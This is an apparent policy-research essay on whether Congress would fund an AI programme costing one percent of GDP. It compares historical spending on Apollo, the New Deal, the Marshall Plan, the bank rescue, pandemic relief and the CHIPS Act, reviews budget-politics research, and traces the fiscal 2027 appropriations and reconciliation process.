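Apollo never had steady majority support. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, collected surveys from the 1960s and found only one in which more than half of Americans thought the programme was worth the cost. The figure in that survey, taken at the time of the first landing, was 53 percent. Throughout the decade, 45 to 60 percent thought the government was spending too much on space.

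Appeals to the race with the Soviet Union didn't produce a majority either. In a 1965 poll reported by Gallup (1999), 39 percent wanted the United States to do everything possible, regardless of cost, to reach the Moon first. In a 1964 poll cited in another Gallup release (1999), only 26 percent agreed that the country should "go all out to beat the Russians" there. Enthusiasm peaked around December 1968, when Apollo 8 orbited the Moon. According to Scientific American's *Apollo 8*, that was the only time in the late 1960s when as many people wanted the government to "do more" in space as wanted it to "do less", with about 30 percent on each side.

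Launius cautions that these answers depend heavily on the question asked. People who think a programme costs too much don't necessarily want to cancel it. In the summer of 1965, when NASA's funding was at its peak, a third of Americans wanted to cut the space budget and 16 percent wanted to increase it, so about half either accepted the current level or had no opinion. By early 1969, the share who wanted cuts had risen to 40 percent.

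The Moon landing didn't create public demand for more ambitious missions. Within days of Apollo 11's return, Gallup asked whether the United States should set money aside to land an astronaut on Mars, and 39 percent were in favour while 53 percent were opposed.

According to Scientific American, many scientists considered human spaceflight expensive, dangerous and largely symbolic, and many military leaders also opposed it.

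### Why Congress paid anyway

Launius attributes the decision to Cold War politics. In the early 1960s the two superpowers were competing for international prestige, and spaceflight let them do so without fighting. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957 and the first astronaut in 1961, so members of Congress knew what the contest was and who was ahead. Most voters who thought Apollo too expensive cared more about other issues. In the abstract of a later article, which Cowing (2018) reproduces in *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal*, Launius goes further, arguing that public support for NASA mattered less than most writers have assumed and that a small base of supporters advanced the agency's work.

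Where NASA spent the money helped to create such supporters. It built its mission control centre in Houston, launched from Florida, managed the Saturn rockets from Alabama and tested their engines in Mississippi. Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of NASA's budget, represented Houston. Contractors in California built the $3.8 billion command and service module, and a company on Long Island, New York, built the $2.4 billion lunar module. California received the largest share of the contracts, but enough work went to other states that many members of Congress had constituents whose jobs depended on Apollo.

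Two presidents also supported Apollo. Lyndon Johnson had pressed for the Moon landing as Kennedy's vice president, and after he became president when Kennedy was assassinated in 1963, he defended the program as a promise to Kennedy.

Economic growth made Apollo easier to fund. GDP in current dollars rose by more than 40 percent between 1961 and 1966, and tax revenue rose with it, so Congress could increase NASA's budget fivefold and cut income taxes in 1964 without a large deficit. In fiscal 1966, when NASA's spending peaked, the federal deficit was about half a percent of GDP.

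NASA's current return to the Moon gives some idea of how much the Soviet rivalry added to Apollo's funding. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing. Artemis, which began in 2017, should cost about $105 billion by the same point, or about $10 billion a year. That is roughly a third as much money from an economy several times larger. The comparison is imperfect because Artemis could build on existing rockets and sixty years of experience, and China now has a lunar programme of its own. Still, without the Cold War, the United States has spent only about 0.03 percent of GDP a year on landing people on the Moon.

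### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with energy research in 2009, when some politicians were calling for a "Manhattan Project" for energy. Besides funding, it looked at how threatened the country felt, how clear the goal was and who would use the technology. All three are relevant to AI, as is the room in the federal budget.

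Both projects were responses to a threat that Congress took seriously. The army feared a German bomb, and Apollo followed a run of Soviet successes in space. The United States now competes with China over AI, which is why the commission recommended an AI Manhattan Project to Congress. But a commercial and technical race is less visible than a war, and it has not yet produced an event like Gagarin's flight.

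The goals were also simple to check, since anyone could tell whether a bomb had exploded or astronauts had returned from the Moon. People disagree about what would count as artificial general intelligence, usually described as AI that can do most of what people can do, so a government couldn't easily say when it had finished. The Genesis Mission's goal of doubling the productivity of American research is no easier to verify. Congress could set a more concrete target, such as a certain amount of computing power by a certain date, but voters might find it hard to care about.

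The government was the only customer for an atomic bomb and for a Moon rocket, so if Congress hadn't paid, no one would have. But AI companies sell to businesses and consumers and raise their own money, so a member of Congress can reasonably ask why taxpayers should pay as well.

Congress also has less room in the budget now. In the 1940s it borrowed heavily because the country was at war, and in the 1960s a growing economy covered much of the cost of Apollo. The deficit in fiscal 2026 is close to 6 percent of GDP, more than ten times its share in 1966. Congress could borrow another one percent of GDP for AI, but members would have to defend that choice against other uses of the money.

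Some of these conditions hold for AI. The president has endorsed a federal AI programme, and the national laboratories taking part are in many states. Nearly three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's spending went on plant and the rest on running it, according to Wellerstein's figures. A national AI project would likewise spend much of its budget on buildings, equipment and power supply. A government can spend money on those far faster than it can train researchers, so a shortage of things to buy would limit an AI project less than it limits most science programmes.

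Energy research is the closest thing to a test of these conditions without a military threat. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, drivers could see the problem at petrol stations, and in 1977 President Jimmy Carter called the effort to solve it the "moral equivalent of war". Federal spending on energy technology rose quickly, but it peaked at 0.1 percent of GDP in 1980, a quarter of the peak for the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The programme tried to provide secure, affordable and clean energy at once, and private companies were supposed to use the results. The budget fell when oil prices dropped in the 1980s.

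Invoking the Manhattan Project hasn't always been enough to win votes for research funding. In June 2009 the House rejected, by 256 votes to 172, an amendment containing a bill called the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence, which offered prizes and grants for better cars, buildings, fuels and reactors. The amendment would have replaced a major climate bill that the House passed the same day, so many members were voting to protect that bill rather than to oppose energy research.

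## When have democracies spent more than one percent of GDP without a military threat?

Elected legislatures have several times spent more than one percent of GDP on a single programme without a military threat, nearly always during an economic collapse or a pandemic. Most of the money went on wages for the unemployed, payments to households and firms, or bank rescues. No democracy seems to have spent that share on one unproven technology, although Germany came fairly close with its subsidies for renewable power.

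### Paying the unemployed in the 1930s

The New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression, is the clearest American case. Unemployment had reached 25 percent when he took office in 1933, and no foreign power was threatening the country. In 1935 he asked Congress for $4.8 billion in a single bill, nearly 7 percent of that year's GDP. According to *Emergency Relief Appropriation Act of 1935*, an encyclopedia entry, $4 billion would create jobs for about 3.5 million people on relief, and $800 million would pay for winding down the old relief programme. The bill stalled because trade unions wanted the new jobs to pay standard local wages, but Congress passed it that April.

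Most of the jobs came from a new agency, the Works Progress Administration (WPA), which hired people to build roads, schools and water mains. In February 1936, all the federal works programmes together employed 3.8 million people, more than nine in ten of them from the relief rolls (Works Progress Administration, 1936). The *Final Report on the WPA Program, 1935-43* (1946), published under the agency's later name, the Work Projects Administration, puts the federal cost at $10.1 billion over eight years. About 8.5 million people worked for the agency at some point, and nearly a quarter of American families depended on its wages.

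That cost averages about 1.2 percent of GDP a year, using the GDP figures in *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2009, Historical Tables*. The share was higher in the busiest years. In fiscal 1939 the WPA employed an average of more than 3 million people. At its average pay of $54.33 a month, their wages alone would have cost about $2 billion, or 2.2 percent of GDP.

Estimates for the whole New Deal are much larger but harder to interpret. *How Recent Fiscal Interventions Compare with the New Deal* (Dupor, 2021) puts the total at $41.7 billion over roughly six years, or 40 percent of GDP in 1929. But total federal spending in fiscal 1934 to 1939 was only about $45 billion, so Dupor's figure probably includes loans or programmes that existed before Roosevelt. The WPA is a safer example because its spending exceeded one percent of GDP without counting either.

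Congress treated these laws as emergency measures and gave up some of its usual control for speed. Fishback and Kachanovskaya (2016), in *The New Deal and Executive Control of the Distribution of Federal Funds*, compared them with the laws of the 1920s, when a formula set each state's share of highway money and Congress approved harbour projects individually. The early relief laws left much more to the president. States with many swing voters received more New Deal money than their other characteristics would explain, mostly through relief programmes.

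### Rebuilding Europe and building highways

The Marshall Plan, which helped western Europe recover after the Second World War, also passed one percent of US GDP. The Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018) lists funds of $6.2 billion for the first 15 months, starting in April 1948, $4.1 billion for the next fiscal year and $2.3 billion for the year after. Those sums come to about 1.9, 1.5 and 0.7 percent of GDP. They included some loans, but more than 90 percent of the programme was grants.

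The Marshall Plan had poor prospects at first. Americans had already paid about $11 billion for European relief since the war and wanted tax cuts, and a Republican Congress faced a Democratic president before an election. In early autumn 1947 only half the public had heard of the plan, and many of them opposed it. Cabinet members then toured the country giving speeches, and a citizens' committee lobbied Congress. Its leaders included Henry Stimson and Robert Patterson, who had handled the secret funding requests for the atomic bomb. By December only 17 percent were opposed. The Senate passed the bill in March 1948 by 69 votes to 17, and the House by 329 to 74.

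The Marshall Plan is an imperfect example of spending without a military threat. The administration found that fear of communism was its most persuasive argument, and shortly before the debate the Soviet Union organised a coup in Czechoslovakia. The coup was not an attack on the United States, but it gave voters an identifiable rival. Congress could also afford the plan because the federal government ran a surplus of 4.6 percent of GDP in fiscal 1948. Even then, Congress authorised only one year at a time.

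The money that Congress authorised for the interstate highway system in 1956 averaged about 0.3 percent of GDP a year, well below one percent. The National Archives' *Milestone Documents* gives the total as $25 billion. That was almost 6 percent of GDP in 1956, but it was spread over thirteen fiscal years, from 1957 to 1969. Several highway bills had failed in the previous two years, largely over who should pay. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Highway Policy Under President Eisenhower, 1955-1956* describes how a Senate committee rejected one proposal, from a commission that Eisenhower had appointed, by 9 votes to 4. In 1956 Congress settled the dispute by raising the petrol tax from two to three cents a gallon, and the Senate approved the bill by 89 votes to 1.

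The programme was popular, brought benefits to almost every state, had a new tax to pay for it and had "defense" in its official name, yet it cost less than a third of one percent of GDP each year.

### The financial crisis

In September 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Bush administration asked Congress for $700 billion, nearly 5 percent of GDP, to buy troubled assets from banks. On September 29 the House rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205, and American share prices fell by almost 9 percent that day. Two days later the Senate voted 74 to 25 for a revised bill that added tax breaks and raised the limit on federal deposit insurance. The House passed it on October 3 by 263 votes to 171.

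The $700 billion overstates what the rescue cost. The Treasury paid out about $440 billion, mostly to buy shares in banks and to support car makers and an insurance company, and it recovered most of the money. The federal government records such investments at their expected loss, which was about $150 billion in fiscal 2009, or slightly more than one percent of GDP. CBO later put the final cost at about $31 billion. Congress therefore approved a large risk but a much smaller expected loss, so the vote is weaker evidence about a programme that would spend the money outright.

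The stimulus act of February 2009 consisted of ordinary spending and tax cuts, initially estimated to cost $787 billion over ten years. It passed the House by 246 to 183, with no Republican votes, and the Senate by 60 to 38. Outlays under the act peaked at roughly $235 billion in fiscal 2010, about 1.6 percent of GDP. Much of the money went on unemployment benefits, health care for poor people and aid to state governments, all through existing programmes.

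### Pandemic relief and energy subsidies

Congress spent far more during the Covid-19 pandemic. By Dupor's count, it approved $2.4 trillion in four laws in March and April 2020, another $900 billion that December, and $1.9 trillion in March 2021. The total of $5.2 trillion was 24 percent of 2019 GDP, or about 12 percent a year if spread evenly over two years.

The largest of these laws, the CARES Act, passed the Senate by 96 votes to none, two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and the House approved it without a recorded vote. It sent money directly to most households, raised unemployment benefits and gave small businesses loans that they didn't have to repay if they kept their staff. But the March 2021 law passed the Senate by only 50 to 49, with no Republican votes.

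Other democracies did much the same. Britain's furlough scheme paid most of the wages of people whose employers had no work for them. It supported 11.7 million jobs and cost about £70 billion over eighteen months. In its first year, the scheme alone cost more than 2 percent of GDP.

Germany's response to the energy crisis of 2022 is closer to the Marshall Plan, because a war caused the emergency. After Russia invaded Ukraine and cut gas deliveries, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a fund of up to €200 billion, about 5 percent of GDP, to hold down gas and electricity bills. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, approved the borrowing three weeks later, on October 21. Gas prices then fell, and the government had used less than half of the money when it closed the fund at the end of 2023. Spending was probably close to one percent of GDP a year. German voters felt the danger of unaffordable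 heating bills most directly, but they also saw the war on the news every evening.

### Vaccines and computer chips

The Trump administration launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to develop and produce Covid vaccines within months. Officials backed several candidates that used three different methods, one of which, messenger RNA, had never produced a vaccine that reached the market. They also paid for factories and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work.

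The programme cost roughly $18 billion, or 0.08 percent of GDP. That is about half a percent of what Congress approved for pandemic relief in 2020, and the relief laws provided most of the money. Few government programmes have had a more urgent goal or a clearer benefit to the whole population. But the low cost does not show that Congress would have refused to spend more, because trials and factories for a few vaccines don't cost $200 billion.

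The CHIPS Act of August 2022 is a better test of how much Congress will pay to build a technology industry. It provided $52.7 billion over five years, mainly as grants to companies that build semiconductor factories in the United States. It passed the Senate by 64 votes to 33 and the House by 243 to 187. The direct funding averages about 0.04 percent of GDP a year. CBO expected a tax credit in the same law to cost about $24 billion more, which would still keep the total below 0.1 percent of GDP a year.

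Supporters of the act had strong arguments. A chip shortage had stopped production at car factories, most of the world's advanced chips came from Taiwan, and China was investing heavily in its own industry. Congress still took about two years to get from the first bill to funding. Companies could also have used a larger subsidy, since a single advanced factory can cost $20 billion.

### What the money bought

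The table gives payments where they are known and otherwise spreads the approved sum evenly over the programme's life.

| Programme | Sum | Annual share of GDP | Main use | Military threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WPA, 1935 to 1943 | $10.1 billion | 1.2% on average; more than 2% in fiscal 1939 | Wages on public works | None at the start |
| Marshall Plan, first 15 months | $6.2 billion | 1.9% | Food, fuel and machinery for Europe | Soviet expansion |
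| Interstate highways, 1957 to 1969 | $25 billion | 0.3% | Roads | Cold War; a minor argument |
| Bank rescue, 2008 | $700 billion approved | About 1% in fiscal 2009, counting expected losses | Investments in banks and other firms | None |
| Stimulus, 2009 | $787 billion | 1.6% in fiscal 2010, excluding tax cuts | Benefits, aid to states, public works | None |
| Pandemic relief, 2020 and 2021 | $5.2 trillion | About 12% | Payments to households, firms and states | None |
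| German energy fund, 2022 and 2023 | €200 billion approved | About 1% | Lower energy bills | War in Ukraine |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | About $18 billion | 0.08% | Vaccines | None |
| CHIPS Act, 2022 | $52.7 billion | 0.04% | Chip factories and research | Rivalry with China |

Every programme that reached one percent responded to an emergency that was already affecting people, and used methods that governments understood, such as building roads (the WPA) or posting cheques (the Treasury). Most also paid very large numbers of people. The bank rescue was an exception because it paid several hundred firms, which may be one reason the House at first voted it down.

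Germany's support for renewable electricity is the best counterexample. A law passed in 2000 guaranteed high prices for power from wind turbines and solar panels, when solar power cost many times more than power from coal. Electricity customers paid the difference through a surcharge on their bills. By the late 2010s the surcharge raised about €25 billion a year, or roughly three-quarters of one percent of GDP. Much of the money paid for panels and turbines built years earlier, when they were far more expensive. The law promised a price to anyone who built a solar panel or a turbine, so the cost grew as more people built them, although parliament never voted for €25 billion in a single year.

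France's nuclear programme fell further short of one percent of GDP. Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced it in 1974, after the oil price shock, and the state electricity company eventually built most of the country's 58 reactors under it. The French national audit office has put the construction cost of all 58 at about €83 billion in 2010 prices. Spread over the main building years, this is a little under half a percent of GDP a year. The company borrowed much of the money and recovered it from customers, so parliament didn't have to fund that part from the budget. The programme also took its basic reactor design from an American one already in commercial use.

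These two cases weaken the pattern. Democracies can put large sums into a technology if the cost builds up slowly and appears on electricity bills instead of in the budget. But neither case would quite have met the threshold, and what customers pay through their bills counts as government spending only under a broad definition.

New technology can also get money as part of a larger package. The 2009 stimulus contained roughly $20 billion for research, including $10 billion for the National Institutes of Health. Research agencies would have had little chance of getting that much in a normal year. If AI received the same share of a future stimulus, about 2.5 percent, Congress would have to pass a package worth more than $12 trillion to give it $320 billion, so AI would instead need to be the main purpose of the law, or close to it.

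No unproven technology has received one percent of GDP, and another reason may be that none has needed it. Apollo reached its goal on less than half a percent of GDP a year, and Warp Speed on less than a tenth of a percent. Berg and Ho's estimate suggests that a national AI project could absorb much more. No legislature has had to decide whether to fund a technology that expensive, so the historical record can't settle how one would react. But lawmakers who approved trillions of dollars in a hurry gave nearly all of it to people and organisations in immediate trouble.

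### Why budgets jump

Most programme budgets change little from year to year, but a few change enormously. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner explained this in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) with a theory called punctuated equilibrium. Legislators can concentrate on only a few problems at once, so they renew most programmes with small adjustments and overlook signs of trouble. When they finally notice a problem, they increase the budget sharply to make up for years of neglect.

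Jones and Baumgartner studied yearly changes in US federal budget authority since 1947, divided into about 60 categories. They found far more tiny changes and far more huge ones than in a bell curve, which the changes should roughly follow if Congress adjusted each programme steadily in response to many small pieces of news. Later studies, some by the same researchers, found a similar pattern in Canada and several European countries.

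The pattern is well established but of limited help to forecasters. It suggests that years of small AI budgets don't rule out a sudden increase, and South Korea's tripling of its AI budget in a year is the kind of change the theory predicts. But forecasters can't use the pattern to tell which programme will jump next. The changes are also relative to each programme's previous budget, so many of the largest jumps involve small programmes that hardly affect total spending. Even a tripling would leave federal AI spending far below one percent of GDP.

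*After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, examines how focusing events turn legislators' attention to a problem. These are sudden, harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time, and Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. For example, Congress had argued over oil spill legislation for more than a decade when the Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, and it passed a major law the following year.

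But disasters didn't always have this effect. Birkland found that earthquakes led to more debate about prevention than hurricanes did, partly because earthquake scientists and engineers were organised and had proposals ready. After hurricanes, Congress mostly discussed relief. He later found that governments often learned little from disasters or forgot what they had learned.

The bank rescue fits both theories. Regulators and legislators had paid too little attention to risky mortgages for years, and then a bank failure and a crash in share prices forced them to act within weeks. The crash alone may not have changed the result in the House, though, because the Senate had also made the bill more attractive. Birkland mainly studies what gets onto the agenda, and an event that leads to hearings or a new safety law doesn't necessarily lead to much spending. The Oil Pollution Act, for example,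 made companies pay for more of the damage they caused, at little cost to taxpayers.

### Does emergency spending last?

Forecasters also care whether a burst of spending would last. The economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman argued in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961) that crises raise government spending permanently. In their account, voters normally limit how much tax they will pay, but accept higher taxes during a war or another major upheaval. Afterwards they are used to the higher taxes, so the government can keep much of the revenue and spend it on other things. British public spending rose from around 12 percent of national output before the First World War to about a quarter in the 1920s.

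The economic historian Robert Higgs made a related claim in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). As Fishback and Kachanovskaya summarise it, emergencies let political leaders expand their authority and change what the public expects of government, so its role never quite returns to what it was. Higgs was concerned with power as well as money, and some of the growth he described doesn't appear in budgets.

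The Depression supports both arguments. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Federal Net Outlays as Percent of Gross Domestic Product* (2013), federal spending rose from 3.0 percent of GDP in 1929 to 9.8 percent in 1939. Part of the early increase came from falling GDP, which shrank by about two-fifths between fiscal 1930 and 1933 while spending rose by about two-fifths. But by fiscal 1940, GDP in dollars was back to its 1930 level, and federal spending was still almost three times as large a share of GDP as it had been in 1930.

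The evidence from later crises is weaker. Federal spending reached 43.6 percent of GDP in 1944 but fell to 11.6 percent by 1948, less than two percentage points above its 1940 level. It rose again during the Korean War and stayed higher because the Cold War continued. After the financial crisis, spending rose from 20 percent of GDP in fiscal 2007 to more than 24 percent in 2009, then returned to near 20 percent by the mid-2010s. It is now 23.3 percent, up from about 21 percent in 2019, before the pandemic, but interest payments and the cost of an ageing population account for much of the increase.

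Even where total spending stays high, the emergency programme usually ends. Roosevelt ordered the WPA to close in December 1942, after war production had created enough private jobs. The Marshall Plan lasted about four years, and the pandemic payments to households stopped in 2021. The parts of the New Deal that survived, such as Social Security pensions, were established by permanent laws and paid people who would vote to keep them. An AI programme that began as an emergency measure could therefore exceed one percent of GDP for a year or two and then shrink, as Apollo's budget did, unless Congress also established it by permanent law and gave it a similar base of voters.

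### Whether voters reward preparation

Most of an AI programme's benefits would come later, and some supporters would present it as protection against a future danger. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes the economic case for such protection. He estimates that the United States in effect spent 4 percent of GDP, through lost economic activity, to deal with a 0.3 percent risk of death from Covid. In most scenarios of his model, it is worth spending at least one percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk from advanced AI. That money would go on safety rather than on building more capable systems, but it would count towards the threshold.

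Politicians have less reason to prepare for a disaster if voters only reward them for cleaning up afterwards. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters behave this way, using county-level data on disaster damage, federal spending and votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each election, they added up what the government had spent in each county over the previous three years on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time, so that its usual loyalty to one party wouldn't distort the results, and removed changes that affected the whole country.

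Disaster relief won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points in the county, or roughly $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on votes, although each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The federal government was spending $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

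Healy and Malhotra also examined why voters ignored preparedness spending. Uncertainty about who deserved the credit was probably not the main reason, because voters ignored even projects that a president had started and finished within one term. Larger projects won no more votes than small ones. The form of the payment mattered more, since relief won votes when it went directly to individuals but had no clear effect when it paid for shared needs, such as clearing debris. A data centre is more like a flood wall than a cheque, because few voters would receive anything from it directly.

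The study is a limited guide to AI spending. Excluding grants to fire departments, preparedness spending never exceeded $1.59 per person over three years, and voters may not have noticed it. One percent of GDP is more than $900 per person every year, which voters would certainly notice, although they might punish the government for the spending.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that the public doesn't care about preparation. Its 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults found that 69 percent would put disaster prevention ahead of relief, while 20 percent would put relief first. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also preferred prevention. The gap hardly changed after respondents read arguments for relief, and a second survey in 2023, when Covid was less on people's minds, gave similar results.

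They then asked people to judge imaginary governors running for re-election. Some had increased spending on disaster prevention or relief by raising taxes and cutting other programmes, and others had not. Increasing prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. Real votes give this finding some support. Since 1990, voters have passed nine of the eleven disaster-prevention proposals (82 percent) that state legislatures put on general-election ballots, compared with 75 percent of all proposals legislatures put on those ballots. One of the prevention measures cost $6 billion.

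Both studies can be right. People in the survey knew what each governor had done, whereas voters in Healy and Malhotra's counties may never have heard about a new flood wall. Relief is easier to notice because it follows a disaster that is already in the news. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention, which would discourage legislators from spending on prevention or publicising it. A government that wanted to spend heavily on AI could try to inform voters with a campaign like the one for the Marshall Plan.

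Congress has spent little on prevention despite support for it in surveys, even just after a disaster. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed a $65 billion plan, spread over seven to ten years, to prepare for future pandemics with faster vaccines, better tests and early warning systems. It would have cost about 0.03 to 0.04 percent of GDP a year. Congress never funded most of the plan, though it had just approved $5.2 trillion for COVID-19.

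## What would a one percent AI programme have to get through in the budget process?

A $320 billion AI programme would normally need a majority in the House, 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, and it would need them again every year. Congress has faster procedures, but each has its own limits. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon used one that requires only simple majorities to request $350 billion, slightly more than one percent of the GDP projected for 2027. The president's party controlled both chambers and the country was at war with Iran, yet by early December Congress had not approved the money.

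### The ordinary route

Federal agencies plan their budgets more than a year ahead. They send their plans to the Office of Management and Budget, which assembles the president's request. The request is due in Congress on the first Monday in February. If the White House decided in December 2026 to start a national AI project, it could put the project in the fiscal 2028 request, and agencies could begin spending in October 2027 at the earliest.

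Congress creates a programme and funds it in separate steps. Authorising committees write the law that creates the programme, sets its rules and often names a sum that Congress may provide. A civilian AI project would probably go through the House science committee and the Senate committees for commerce and energy. Congress then has to appropriate the money, and it can provide less than the law authorised. The 2022 law that funded chip factories authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated only about $9.1 billion.

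The armed forces have their own authorising law, the annual National Defense Authorization Act. According to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212. In the Senate, a motion to take up the bill got 50 of the 60 votes it needed. Democrats blocked it because they opposed the Iran war and objected to a larger defence budget while the administration was trying to cut other programmes.

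Congress provides the money through 12 appropriations bills. The House and Senate are supposed to agree on a total for the bills in a budget resolution. Their appropriations committees then divide that total among 12 subcommittees, each of which writes one bill. A subcommittee that wants to give AI more has to give something else less, unless the full committee enlarges the subcommittee's share.

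A programme costing one percent of GDP, or about $320 billion, would exceed the discretionary money in every one of these bills except defence, at about $1.07 trillion. The Senate's 2027 bill for science, commerce and justice provides $81 billion, so the AI programme would be four times as large as everything else in it. To fund the programme through any bill other than defence, the other subcommittee chairs would have to accept much smaller shares, or Congress would have to raise total discretionary spending.

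Opponents can block a bill in the Senate unless 60 senators agree to end debate. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so appropriations bills need votes from both. The minority usually wants something in return. Democrats have often insisted that domestic programmes grow along with defence, and they could demand similar increases in return for supporting an AI programme. The combined cost might then be well over $320 billion.

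Betty McCollum, the top Democrat on the House defence appropriations subcommittee, objected that the 2027 defence bill would "mortgage our nation's students" (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). A member of Congress could object to spending on a data centre in almost the same words.

### When the bills are late

Congress seldom finishes its appropriations bills before the fiscal year starts on October 1. By CSIS's count, the Defense Department has begun 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 either in a shutdown or under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies at roughly the previous year's funding. It spent all of fiscal 2025 under one. For fiscal 2026, Congress passed neither the regular bills nor a stopgap in time, and the government shut down for 43 days.

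The Pentagon can't start new programmes or increase production under a stopgap unless Congress writes in an exception, called an anomaly. Established programmes can manage for a few months under these limits, but a fast-growing one would fall far behind its plan. Suppose a new AI office had $10 billion in its first year and planned to spend $320 billion in its second. If Congress passed the second year's funding four months late, the office could spend only about $3.3 billion in that time, at the first year's rate, instead of $107 billion. It would also have trouble ordering chips and power equipment, which suppliers often sell months or years ahead.

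### Reconciliation

Reconciliation avoids the 60-vote requirement. Congress first passes a budget resolution that sets how much particular committees must change spending or taxes. Those committees then write a bill, and the Senate can pass it by simple majority. The money counts as mandatory spending and can remain available for several years.

Reconciliation bills can be large enough to fund a one percent programme. Congress used reconciliation to pass the $1.9 trillion pandemic law of March 2021. In July 2025 the Senate used it to pass a tax and spending bill with about $150 billion for defence, 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie (Breaking Defense, 2025).

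Congress generally adopts one budget resolution for each fiscal year, and so can pass only one reconciliation bill (Ballotpedia, 2026). The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, has said that Congress could use reconciliation again in the same year if it revised the resolution because of an emergency or a change in the economy.

Under the Byrd rule, senators can also strike out provisions that don't affect the budget, or whose effect on it is incidental to some other policy. Funding to buy chips would easily pass this test, but rules on safety testing, on who may use the models or on merging private laboratories might not. In July 2026, Senate Republicans warned that a bill on voter identification would probably fail the test (Axios, 2026, *House GOP passes blueprint for reconciliation 3.0*). Congress might therefore be able to fund a national AI project with 51 votes but need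 60 to decide how it should run.

Getting a narrow majority to agree was the bigger problem in 2026. In its budget documents, the White House said that putting $350 billion of the Pentagon's request into reconciliation would separate Republican priorities from "Democrat waste" and avoid matching increases for domestic programmes. But it also meant that Republicans had to find nearly all the votes themselves.

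Republicans in Congress used their first reconciliation bill of the year for immigration enforcement, which cost $70 billion. On June 9 Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate defence appropriations subcommittee, said that another reconciliation bill was "really not an option" (Insinna, 2026, *‘Not an option’*). Susan Collins, who chairs the full committee, agreed.

House Republicans tried anyway, and in July they passed a $95 billion budget framework by 216 votes to 214 (Washington Examiner, 2026, *House Republicans pass budget framework for $95 billion party-line spending bill*). It included $60 billion for the Pentagon, about a sixth of the request. Some senators thought that was too little for defence, others wanted spending cuts to offset it, and several worried about voting for it just before an election. The Senate put off its vote. By November Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the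 House Armed Services Committee, was saying a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*).

This is the best recent evidence on how Congress treats a one percent request, and it counts against an AI programme of that size. The Pentagon had a war, depleted missile stocks and suppliers in many congressional districts. A civilian AI programme would be unlikely to win approval more easily.

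Still, the failure doesn't prove that Congress would refuse any increase so large. The defence committees in both chambers were willing to add about $242 billion, or 0.7 percent of GDP, to the Pentagon's regular annual budget, according to Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026). The increase is only $91 billion if the earlier total includes the reconciliation money available in 2026. The $350 billion would have come on top of this increase and would have helped pay for an unpopular war.

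### The autonomous warfare request

The item most closely connected to AI in the Pentagon's request was $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). The group took over from Replicator, a 2023 programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, mainly to counter China. DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, so the Pentagon was asking for about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

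Only $1 billion of the Pentagon's $54.6 billion drone plan was in the regular budget. The rest depended on reconciliation. Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, told reporters that the department had put priorities in reconciliation because it would have more freedom over when to commit the money, some were one-time increases, and some technologies were changing quickly (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*).

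The group could hardly have spent the whole sum in a year. It has too few contracting officers, lawyers and programme managers, according to *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, a commentary in Defense One. Reconciliation would also have given it up to five years to commit the money. Spread evenly over five years, $54.6 billion is about $11 billion a year, or 0.03 percent of GDP. A new AI agency with $320 billion would face a much larger staff shortage, although it could sign a few very big contracts for data centres instead of thousands of small ones for drones.

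In June the House Appropriations Committee gave the group $1 billion, less than 2 percent of the request. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed an "additional" $3 billion and spread it across the military services. If that is on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, the Senate total is $4 billion, or 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted. That would still be nearly 18 times the group's 2026 budget.

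Most of the $54.6 billion request for autonomous weapons was outside the part of the budget that the two committees' annual bills cover, so neither committee voted on whether the weapons were worth that much. But the senators did move some of the reconciliation requests into their bill, and their choices give a better idea of their priorities.

### Why the Senate committee preferred annual funding

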